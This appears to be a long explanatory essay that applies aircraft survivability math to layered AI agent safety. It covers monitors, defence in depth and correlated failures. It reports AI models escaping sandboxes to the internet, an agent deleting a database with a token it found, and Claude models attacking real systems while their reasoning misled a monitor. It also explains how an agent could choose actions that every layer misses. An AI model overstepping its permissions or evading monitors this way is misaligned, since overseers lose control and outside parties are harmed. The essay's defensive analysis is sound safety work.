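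The absolute values depend on choices that have no equivalent in measuring an aircraft. Weighting every unneeded action equally would raise Permission Assistant's leakage from 0.081 to 0.207 and move the system from first to fourth among the five. AC4A's leakage ranged from 0.096 to 0.136 in three runs of the same tests, because a model writes its rules. The tests are also a constructed sample, so a leakage of 0.1 does not mean that one error in ten would cause harm.

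Muruaga scores resources instead of actions. Each resource gets a "blast radius" between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.4 for how many people or systems it affects, 0.4 for how hard the damage is to undo, and 0.2 for how sensitive the data are. In his illustrative table, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer record 0.72, sending external email 0.78 and a live database 0.88. Every action uses up part of a fixed budget, which by default shrinks by 30% at each delegation. A main agent with a budget of 1.0 therefore gives its sub-agent 0.7, which is too little to access the last three resources. The score is useful for setting limits, but 0.88 is an assigned severity rating, not an 88% chance of loss.

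*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius as the largest distance between any two actions it can take, and gives a second version that includes the agent's influence on other agents. In the paper's example, including that influence raises one agent's radius from 0.055 to 0.219. But an agent with only one possible action has a radius of zero, even if that action is deleting the payroll database, so the radius measures how varied an agent's actions are more than how harmful they could be.

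Money would be the closest equivalent to a physical unit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within reach. Dollars can be added up across accounts, but there is no agreed way to weigh a missed payday against a leaked salary list. The paper also warns that past rates are a poor guide to the probability of a harmful action, because such actions are too rare and adversaries too adaptable. None of these measures supplies the component probabilities in the 100-permission example. To get them, the payroll company would have to misuse each permission on a copy of its systems and see whether staff still got paid.

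## When is limiting exposure worth more than hardening?

A company that has estimated P(H) and P(K|H) can spend money on making hits rarer or less harmful. Aircraft designers compare such options by how much each one lowers the product of the two probabilities, and by its price, added weight and effect on performance. With an AI agent, much of the downside may be work that the agent can no longer do.

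### Twelve methods

*Encapsulation of Large Scale Policy Assisting Computer Models* (Sathisan, 1985), a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, lists five ways to reduce susceptibility and seven ways to reduce vulnerability. The aircraft examples below are typical. The last column is an analogy, with gaps where an AI deployment has nothing comparable.

| Method | Lowers | On an aircraft | For the payroll agent |
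|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | P(H) | Reflecting less radar energy | Not telling the agent about systems it does not need |
| Countermeasures | P(H) | Jamming, decoys | A monitor that blocks actions, a fake credential that raises an alarm |
| Tactics | P(H) | Flying outside the range of missiles | No permission or connection to the bank |
| Performance | P(H) | Speed, tight turns | None |
| Threat suppression | P(H) | Attacking the enemy's missile sites | Training the model not to cause harm |
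| Redundancy | P(K\|H) | A second hydraulic line, well away from the first | A backup under a separate account |
| Component isolation | P(K\|H) | Moving an air intake away from a fuel tank | Separate networks, so that damage does not spread |
| Component elimination | P(K\|H) | Removing a part whose failure could be fatal | Deleting salary records the company no longer needs |
| Shielding | P(K\|H) | Armour around the crew | Encrypting the records and keeping the key elsewhere |
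| Material hardening | P(K\|H) | Tougher rotor blades | None distinct from shielding |
| Passive damage suppression | P(K\|H) | Foam in the fuel tanks | A delay before any deletion takes effect |
| Active damage suppression | P(K\|H) | An extinguisher that detects fire | An automatic halt |

Hiding a system from the agent is much weaker than withholding access to it. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Whether a measure counts as limiting exposure or as hardening also depends on timing. Halting the agent before it reaches the database lowers P(H), while halting it afterwards can only limit the damage.

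### Finding the cheapest reduction

The risk in one encounter is P(H) × P(K|H), so halving either factor halves the risk. With the earlier figures of 0.2 for P(H) and 0.5 for P(K|H), the enemy brings down ten aircraft in a hundred, and halving either factor saves five of them. Because risk falls in proportion to the cut in either factor, taking 0.1 off P(H) halves it, while taking 0.1 off P(K|H) lowers it by only a fifth.

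Money should therefore go wherever the next proportional cut costs least. Suppose the payroll company gets these invented quotes:

| | By limiting exposure | By hardening |
|---|---|---|
| First halving | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Second halving | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Third halving | $160,000 | $60,000 |

With $100,000, the company can buy the first two halvings in each column and cut its risk to a sixteenth. Spending it all on one column would buy only two halvings and cut the risk to a quarter. Concentrating on one factor makes sense only if further cuts to that factor stay cheap.

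The company can use the rule to rank its options, but not to decide when to stop. If a loss would cost $1 million and the risk starts at 10% a year, the first halving of the risk saves an average of $50,000 a year. The fourth saves only $6,250 a year, so if it costs $40,000, it takes more than six years to pay for itself.

Two options that prevent the same number of losses may leave different amounts of damage. Suppose the enemy would otherwise hit twenty aircraft and destroy ten of them. Halving P(H) reduces the hits to ten, with five aircraft lost and five returning damaged. Halving P(K|H) also reduces the losses to five, but the enemy still hits twenty aircraft and fifteen return damaged. If repairs are expensive, or if restoring each database loses the payroll staff a day of work, limiting exposure is better than hardening at the same price.

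### When one change affects both factors

The rule assumes that improving one factor does not change the other. Sathisan warns that a large or heavy modification can reduce an existing aircraft's performance, which is one of the listed ways to avoid being hit. Suppose, in an example the thesis does not work through, that armour lowers P(K|H) from 0.5 to 0.4 but its weight raises P(H) from 0.2 to 0.25. The risk is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, the same as before (0.2 × 0.5). If P(H) rises any further, the armoured aircraft is more likely to be lost than the unarmoured one.

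In general, a change helps only if it lowers the product of P(H) and P(K|H). A 20% cut in one factor cancels a 25% rise in the other.

Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by starting early. Sathisan gives the example of arranging a new aircraft's airframe and equipment to shield the crew, which may cost nothing.

Backups create a similar conflict for the payroll company. A second copy of the salary records makes it more likely that staff get paid on Friday, but it is also one more copy that could leak. The company has to check each measure against every loss it cares about, because a measure that lowers P(K|H) for one loss can raise P(H) for another.

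Sathisan's model adds the effects of limiting exposure and hardening instead of multiplying them. This hardly matters for small changes. Cutting both factors by 10% lowers a 10% risk to 8.1%, and the model gives 8%. But halving both factors lowers the risk to 2.5%, while the model gives zero.

### The Osprey and a model of attack aircraft

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Its designers could not rely much on earlier experience, and engineers began testing the vulnerability of its components in 1984. According to DOT&E's *Live Fire Overview*, part of the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2000, engineers then made hits on the rotor blades more survivable, added automatic fire suppression for the fuel cells, and separated and duplicated critical hydraulics. They also fitted gearboxes that keep running for 30 minutes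 after losing their lubrication.

The blades were an obvious place to start because they make up about a third of the aircraft's presented area, and so would take about a third of random hits. If better blades cut the chance that a blade hit is fatal from 0.3 to 0.1 (invented figures), P(K|H) for the whole aircraft would fall by about 0.07. The same improvement to a part with 3% of the area would lower P(K|H) by 0.006.

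DOT&E puts the cost of the V-22's live-fire tests at less than a quarter of one per cent of the programme's total cost. That figure does not include the new blades, hydraulics or gearboxes, and DOT&E does not say what those cost or how far they lowered P(K|H). The case suggests that finding out where to harden an aircraft is cheap, but it does not show that hardening is cheap.

Sathisan's thesis attaches costs to survivability, although the figures are model inputs rather than combat data. The model, SURMAN, compares a standard attack aircraft with a modified one that costs 93% more. The modification raises the chance of surviving a mission from 96% to about 97.7%, which cuts the chance of loss by 42%, from 4% to 2.3%.

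Sathisan judges the aircraft by the payload delivered per aircraft lost, which is the payload of one mission divided by the chance of losing the aircraft on that mission. The standard aircraft delivers 450,000 pounds per loss and the modified one 883,500, an increase of 96%. The modification increases cost by 93%, so it narrowly passes the model's test, with a ratio of 1.03 between the two increases.

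It passes only because the modified aircraft also carries more. The model assumes that the aircraft's empty weight is 8.1% lower, so it can carry about 20,500 pounds instead of 18,000. With the old payload, deliveries per loss would rise by only 72%, and the ratio would be 0.78. A modification that added weight, as armour does, would do even worse.

The answer also depends on how long the war lasts. The same money buys 1,563 standard aircraft or 810 modified ones, and in the simulation the larger fleet delivers far more at first.

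| Day | Standard fleet: delivered (million lb) | Standard fleet: aircraft lost | Modified fleet: delivered (million lb) | Modified fleet: aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 566 | 1,258 | 436 | 493 |
| 50 | 692 | 1,537 | 647 | 733 |
| 100 | 703 | 1,563 | 709 | 803 |

The modified fleet pulls ahead only after day 85, when the standard fleet is down to about two aircraft. In a three-week war, a planner who cared only about payload would buy the standard aircraft because it is cheaper. But the standard fleet loses more than twice as many aircraft in those three weeks, and the payload measure does not account for their crews.

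In the model's results for fighters, a small improvement in survivability can be worse than none, because the modified aircraft costs 33% more and the same money buys fewer of them. If the modification raises survivability by 1%, the force is 0.88 times as strong as a force of standard fighters bought for the same money. If it raises survivability by 1.7%, the force is 1.03 times as strong.

### Access and usefulness

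Withholding access from an AI agent reduces both exposure and usefulness. Hardening and recovery keep the agent useful, but they have to work after something has gone wrong.

Sathisan's measure can be adapted to compare limiting exposure with hardening. Suppose the payroll agent fixes ten bugs a night, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each night of causing a loss. That is 10,000 fixes per loss on average. Withdrawing one permission would halve the risk but prevent the agent from fixing three of the ten bugs, giving 14,000 fixes per loss. Better backups that also halved the risk would give 20,000, because the agent could still fix all ten.

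The backups look like the better choice, but their benefit is harder to verify in advance. If they prevent only half as many losses as the company expected, the figure drops to about 13,300, slightly worse than withdrawing the permission. The company can confirm tonight that the permission is gone, but it may not learn how good its backups are until the agent has damaged the database.

A ratio of work to losses also works only for losses the company can tolerate more than once. An air force may accept losing one aircraft for every so many tons of bombs dropped. But no number of bug fixes would make up for a loss on the scale that Shah and colleagues have in mind, so for losses of that kind the company should set a limit on the probability of loss before it considers usefulness.

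### OpenAI's two measures

OpenAI's November 2026 measures limit exposure by keeping the company's most capable models off the live internet during training. They also include a form of hardening, the Control Room tool with its 35-second halt, which limits the damage if a model causes harm anyway.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the fullest press account, traces OpenAI's new safety measures to July, when a research model got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now puts three barriers around a model in training: a sandbox that restricts its permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

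Cutting a model's live Internet connection need not remove all the value of web access. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's models now use a stored version of the web during training. They can still practise searching and reading, but nothing they do to a stored page affects the real site. They presumably lose access to recent information and can't practise tasks that need a live service.

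Isolation does not reduce exposure to zero either. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers and that the models found weaknesses.

Both kinds of measure take substantial resources. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research environments. It also estimated that monitoring, which has to raise the alarm before anyone can order a halt, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI has not said how far either measure lowered the risk, so outsiders cannot tell which would halve it with fewer resources.

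The balance changes once a model leaves training. According to 日本時事新聞, employees then use the model for real work, and it has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies less on isolation and more on alignment, automated filters and monitoring. This fits the trade-off rule fairly well. A model in training has not finished its safety training, so it is more likely to attempt something harmful, and it can learn much from a stored copy of the web. After training, an assistant that could not open the company's code would be of little use to its programmers.

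### Recovery after a failure

OpenAI's isolation failed on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours after the alert. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an automatic shutdown should have stopped the job but did not work.

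If staff had decided to stop the job as soon as they began to investigate, and a 35-second halt had worked, the incident would have lasted less than 19 minutes instead of about 165. Nearly all of that would have been the time it took to notice the problem. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but here that would have cut the remaining time by only 3%, so faster detection would have been a better use of effort.

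The new halt acts on the shared system that runs the models, so stopping a model no longer depends on each researcher having written a stop function into their own program. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, OpenAI now stops the job automatically.

Recovery depends on timing in the same way. Suppose the payroll agent damages the database at midnight on Wednesday, 33 hours before the pay run at 9 a.m. on Friday, and restoring it takes 8 hours. Staff have 25 hours to notice the damage. If the chance that it is still unnoticed halves every 10 hours, P(K|H) is about 18%. Cutting the restoration time to 4 hours lowers P(K|H) to 13%. If better checks on the data instead make the chance halve every 5 hours, P(K|H) falls to 3%.

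The US Navy treats recovery as part of a ship's design and tests it with the crew aboard. DOT&E describes trials on the destroyer USS *Laboon* in which officers announced a simulated attack with little or no warning. They then cut power, fire protection, hydraulics and computers, as a real hit might, and the crew had to keep fighting and save the ship. The test programme for this class of destroyer produced more than 120 lessons and a display that shows the bridge crew which systems are damaged. In a separate trial, some systems failed unexpectedly after underwater explosions near another ship of the class, which led to more than 100 changes.

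DOT&E believes that the attack on the USS *Cole* in October 2000 would probably have done much more harm without these improvements. The office was judging its own programme, and it had no unimproved ship to compare with the *Cole*.

The payroll company would learn more from its restoration drills if it modeled them on the *Laboon* trials. A team that can restore a database during a quiet period with every account working may still fail after an agent has locked out the administrator and altered the logs.

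### One strong layer or several weak ones

OpenAI spreads its effort over several layers, an approach known as defence in depth. Oscar Delaney writes in a forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), that he became suspicious of the approach because he had only ever heard people recommend it.

He gives several reasons for layering defences. The first improvements to each layer are usually the cheapest, and different layers can draw on people with different skills. Some layers are needed because they deal with threats that the others don't. Even a layer that seldom stops an attacker may cause delay or give a warning. People are also bad at proving that any single defence works, so having several provides insurance.

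His main argument against it is that an intelligent adversary above a certain level of ability may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, he thinks no quantity of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software would stop a capable state, and that one highly secure layer would be better. More layers also make the system harder to understand, and they can interact in ways an attacker can exploit. These points matter for AI safety because the adversary may be a superhuman AI or a powerful state.

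The replies mostly dispute what defence in depth means. Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank, which nobody would call defence in depth. The commenter zeshen said that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one sometimes fails. On this view, they are not choosing between many poor barriers and one good one, and having two does not justify making either weaker. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so money spent on one layer can't be spent on another. Another commenter, niplav, asked whether the usual picture of stacked cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes in the next, still works when an attacker has many more kinds of move than a picture can show, but nobody replied to the question.

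OscarD's reply to zeshen is right for anyone with a fixed budget. Suppose the same money buys either one layer with a miss rate of 1% or three with miss rates of 20% each. If the three fail independently, their combined miss rate is 0.8%, slightly better than the single layer's. But if there is also more than about a 1 in 500 chance that the agent can get through all three weak layers every time, but not through the strong one, the strong layer is better.

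The strong layer may have an unnoticed flaw, as OscarD also acknowledges. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw and a 1% chance that the agent can defeat all three weak layers, the miss rate is 2.0% for the strong layer and 1.8% for the weak layers together. The better choice then depends on which of these failures is more likely, and a more capable agent is more likely to defeat all the weak layers. Weak layers are also less useful if they share a cause of failure.

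OscarD does not ask anyone to stop work on particular layers, and he thinks even weak ones could be very useful if they failed independently. But he would prefer one strong, easily checked argument that a superintelligent AI is aligned to many vaguer ones, though he admits that such strong arguments are hard to find.

His argument supports limiting exposure when the limit does not depend on outwitting the agent. A more capable agent may be better at deceiving a monitor or destroying backups, but it cannot use a bank connection that does not exist. Isolation that relies on software is less certain, as OpenAI found in July and September. The agent does not need the bank connection to fix bugs, so the payroll company could remove that connection and spend the rest of its budget protecting the code and data the agent has to use.

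## Why do separate safety layers fail together?

In the earlier example, five times as many harmful actions got past both the payroll company's monitor and its human reviewer as would have if the two had failed independently. This happens whenever something makes layers miss the same actions, and beyond two or three layers, the overlap in their misses can matter more than the number of layers.

### Measuring the overlap

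For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers are independent, their joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, p₁p₂. In general, it differs from p₁p₂ by the covariance of their misses, which depends on φ (phi), the correlation between those misses. This correlation is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. It is negative if one layer tends to catch what the other misses.

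For two layers that each miss 10% of actions, a φ of 0.4 gives 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate on what the first let through |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

φ can be misleading when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose one layer misses 10% of actions, the other misses 1%, and the weaker layer also misses everything the stronger one misses. The weaker layer then adds no protection, but φ is only 0.30. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software, uses a ratio that avoids this problem. It divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the layers failed independently. The ratio is 4.6 in the example with a φ of 0.4, and 10 in this one.

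### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model when there are more than two components. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables all the components at once, and the remaining failures are independent. For n layers with a miss rate of p each, the joint miss rate is very nearly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With 10% layers and a β of 0.1, it falls quickly at first and then almost stops.

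| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding layers cannot bring the last column below 1%, because the common cause occurs 1% of the time. Going from three layers to four lowers the joint miss rate by only about 6%. Keeping three layers and halving β lowers it by 45%, to 0.59%. A company with three decent layers should therefore look for what they share before it adds a fourth.

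Tests on pairs of layers could easily overlook the problem. In this example φ is only 0.09 for any two layers, which looks negligible, but the three together miss almost eleven times as many actions as independent layers would. The same three pairwise results are consistent with a joint miss rate of anything from zero to 1.8%. The company has to test all three layers on the same actions to find the true rate.

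Neither formula explains why layers fail together. In an AI deployment, there are at least four possible causes. Some harmful actions are hard for any layer to catch. Layers may use the same model or models with similar training. The agent may choose actions that every layer misses. Layers may also depend on the same infrastructure or assumption.

### Hard cases

Layers that share nothing can still fail together if some cases are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this for N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a computer takes the majority answer.

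They illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time, but they actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². The difference arises because both coins always face the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

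Suppose, similarly, that the payroll company's monitor and reviewer each miss 64% of the subtlest tenth of harmful actions and 4% of the rest, or 10% overall. For any given action their mistakes are unrelated, but an action the monitor misses is probably subtle, so the reviewer is more likely to miss it too. Together they miss 4.2% of harmful actions. A third layer like them would reduce this to 2.6%, whereas three independent layers with the same overall miss rate would miss 0.1%.

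In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the rate at which two programs fail together is the square of their average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty between inputs. Their failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, however rarely the programs fail. In one illustration, programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, and only a tenth of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. Getting a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if their failures were independent, but takes seventeen in the model.

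Adding programs can even make a majority vote less accurate. If 60% of programmers would get a particular input wrong, a majority of three programs gets it wrong 65% of the time, and larger groups are wrong even more often. Safety layers avoid this problem if any one of them can stop an action. Three layers that each independently miss a certain kind of action 60% of the time let it through 22% of the time.

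One remedy is to use layers that tend to miss different things. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods and showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. In the payroll example, suppose the reviewer is weak on a different tenth of the actions from the monitor. Each still misses 10% of actions overall, but both miss the same action only 0.64% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

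### Twenty-seven programs

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. A year later, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a large experiment on the question, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

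Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one would be expected.

One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed all of those tests too. Running the second program as a backup for the first would therefore have prevented none of those failures. Yet φ for this pair is only 0.59, because the second program failed 936 tests in all.

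Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson point out that they tested only one fairly small problem. They conclude that redundancy may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless.

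### Shared models and motives

Two AI models may have more in common than two students do. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs calculated the wrong circle around three points.

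Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

This experiment cannot separate the effect of shared training from that of hard cases, because people also made similar mistakes on this problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them by comparing groups of programs from the same model with groups from different models. Across 224 programming problems, voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independence would give, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models therefore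 helps, but a large overlap in failures remains. Both studies tested programs, so AI monitors still need to be tested separately.

Ghanem warns that buying models from different vendors removes only some of what they share. The models may still have been trained on the same public data, be built on the same base model, or run with the same tools and instructions. Ordinary code analysers and mathematical proofs do not share a language model's blind spots, but they cover only certain kinds of flaw and cannot reveal that the specification is wrong.

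Models may share motives as well as mistakes. Shlegeris gives the example of a randomly chosen colleague reviewing an employee's code, which works well in a company with very few spies. If one employee in 100 is a spy, the author and reviewer are both spies about once in 10,000 reviews. But if the author and reviewer are copies of one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned, the chance that both are misaligned is also 1%. The second copy might still catch honest mistakes, but it would be a poor safeguard against deliberate sabotage.

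### Seven techniques, seven conditions

The techniques that developers use to align a model may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this affects the risk. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and 10% if they always fail together.

To look for shared weaknesses, they checked whether each of seven techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. Five are close enough to current methods to be fairly affordable, or might become so. Three of these work by feedback: people rate the model's answers, another AI rates them using written principles, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In the fourth, debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In the fifth, representation engineering, developers find and alter patterns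 inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay much for safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model pretends to be aligned early in training | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
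| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Lessons from training generalise dangerously | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

A developer who combined the three feedback methods would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore call for more research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general system that uses debate.

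The other two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, cost more but have fewer weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act. In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one. Dung and Mai's text lists deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, but their table does not.

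Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. In their table, "may fail" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so the table can't be used to estimate φ or β. One shared condition that is likely to occur could matter more than four unlikely ones. All seven techniques concern how developers build and train the model, so the analysis doesn't cover monitoring or other outside controls. Dung and Mai consider those controls promising because they work so differently from these techniques.

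### An agent that chooses

Even layers whose failures are uncorrelated can fail together if the agent chooses its actions. Suppose there are 100 types of harmful action and each of two layers misses 10 of them, with one type missed by both. An action of a randomly chosen type gets past both layers 1% of the time, the same rate as if they failed independently, so φ is zero. An agent that knows which type both layers miss can choose it and get past them every time.

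As with permissions, the danger depends on what the agent knows. If it knows only what the first layer misses, it has ten types to choose from. One of them also gets past the second layer, so the agent succeeds 10% of the time. The company could hold the success rate at 10% instead of 100% by hiding the details of one layer from the agent, at least until the agent learned more.

A fully informed agent can get through if any action gets past every layer, however low the joint miss rate is. If the first two layers both miss only one of 100 action types, a third layer that misses a random tenth of types has a 90% chance of catching it. But a real agent has far more than 100 ways to act. With 1,000 types, two layers that each miss a random 100 have about ten misses in common, and the third layer has only a 35% chance of catching all ten.

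Tests with randomly chosen actions would not reveal this danger. The company also needs testers who know how the layers work and search for an action that passes all of them.

### Putting up bumpers

In 2025, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposed a plan that depends heavily on safety layers not failing together. The plan is for early AI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, and it accepts that developers may not know in advance whether their training will work. They would therefore build "many largely-independent lines of defense" to detect misalignment, including studies of the model's internal workings, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If one of these gave a warning, the developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

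Anthropic does not expect any one method to be reliable enough, but thinks about half a dozen together could be. To catch weaknesses in the combination, it recommends that testers who know all the defences deliberately build a misaligned model to get past them. The defences need work if the testers succeed, but their failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

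Anthropic acknowledges that repeating the cycle until a model passes all the tests may eventually select a misaligned model that happens to pass. Suppose each training attempt has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and each of six tests misses a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the first model to pass has less than a 1% chance of being misaligned. If a tenth of each test's misses have a common cause that makes all six tests miss together, the chance is 21%.

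The number of safe attempts depends on how many tests developers have and how good they are. Anthropic thinks that developers with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening the tests much, while those with only two or three tests could have problems after a handful of attempts. It also expects the plan to become less reliable once models reason much better than people, because such models might find ways around the tests that no human tester had thought of.

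### Shared infrastructure and assumptions

If the payroll company runs its monitor, logs and shutdown system on one server, a single fault can disable all three. A shared assumption can also make several layers fail together, and it is harder to see on a diagram. If everyone believes the agent's machine has no connection to the bank, nobody may think to monitor transfers.

A false assumption played a large part in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The model was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in a test environment built by an outside company had left the connection open.

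| Model | What happened | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped | Part of a simulation, until it recognised that the target was real |
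| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

This can reasonably be called a common-cause failure. The same kind of error broke the isolation in all seven runs, so they do not count as seven independent failures. The belief that the isolation worked also affected other layers. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), explains that the models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse so that testers could measure their full abilities. This was safe only if the test environment was contained. Live monitoring of the logs could have exposed the problem sooner. The instructions then gave the models the same false belief.

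The belief could spread from a model to a monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It judged the actions permissible because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

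The configuration error only partly explains what the models did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the error had exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour, that it had not found in its pre-release audits. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly.

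Anthropic reached this view partly by replaying key moments with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unmistakable, when it stopped. Opus 4.7's more important mistake was about permission. It already recognised that its target was real, and further evidence of this only reduced the share of replays in which it went on interacting with the target from 69% to 67%. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and an explicit ban in the instructions cut it to zero.

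A separate incident also suggests that the behaviour had causes separate from any failure of isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so isolation had not failed. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including some that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It found no single root cause, but believes this omission probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

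The configuration error was therefore a common cause of failure for only some of the layers. It removed the isolation, and the belief that the isolation was intact weakened the layers that relied on it. The flaws in the models' training and in the audits would have existed even in a properly isolated test, but they would have done no harm outside it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

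The incidents alone are not enough to estimate β. Estimating how often the models' training failed after the isolation failed would also require counting the runs in which the connection was open and the model did nothing harmful.

The two cases suggest how to make monitors overlap less. Hiding the model's written reasoning from the monitor would have helped with Mythos 5, but in the internal research model's case the monitor probably raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. A company could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that does not, so that an excuse in the reasoning that misleads the first would not directly affect the second.

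Anthropic has also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests that the model cannot solve without going beyond its permitted targets. The payroll company could run a similar test by connecting a copy of the agent's machine to a fake bank, while still telling the agent in its instructions that no connection exists, and checking which of its other layers still work.

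## How much protection do stacked AI safety layers add in experiments?

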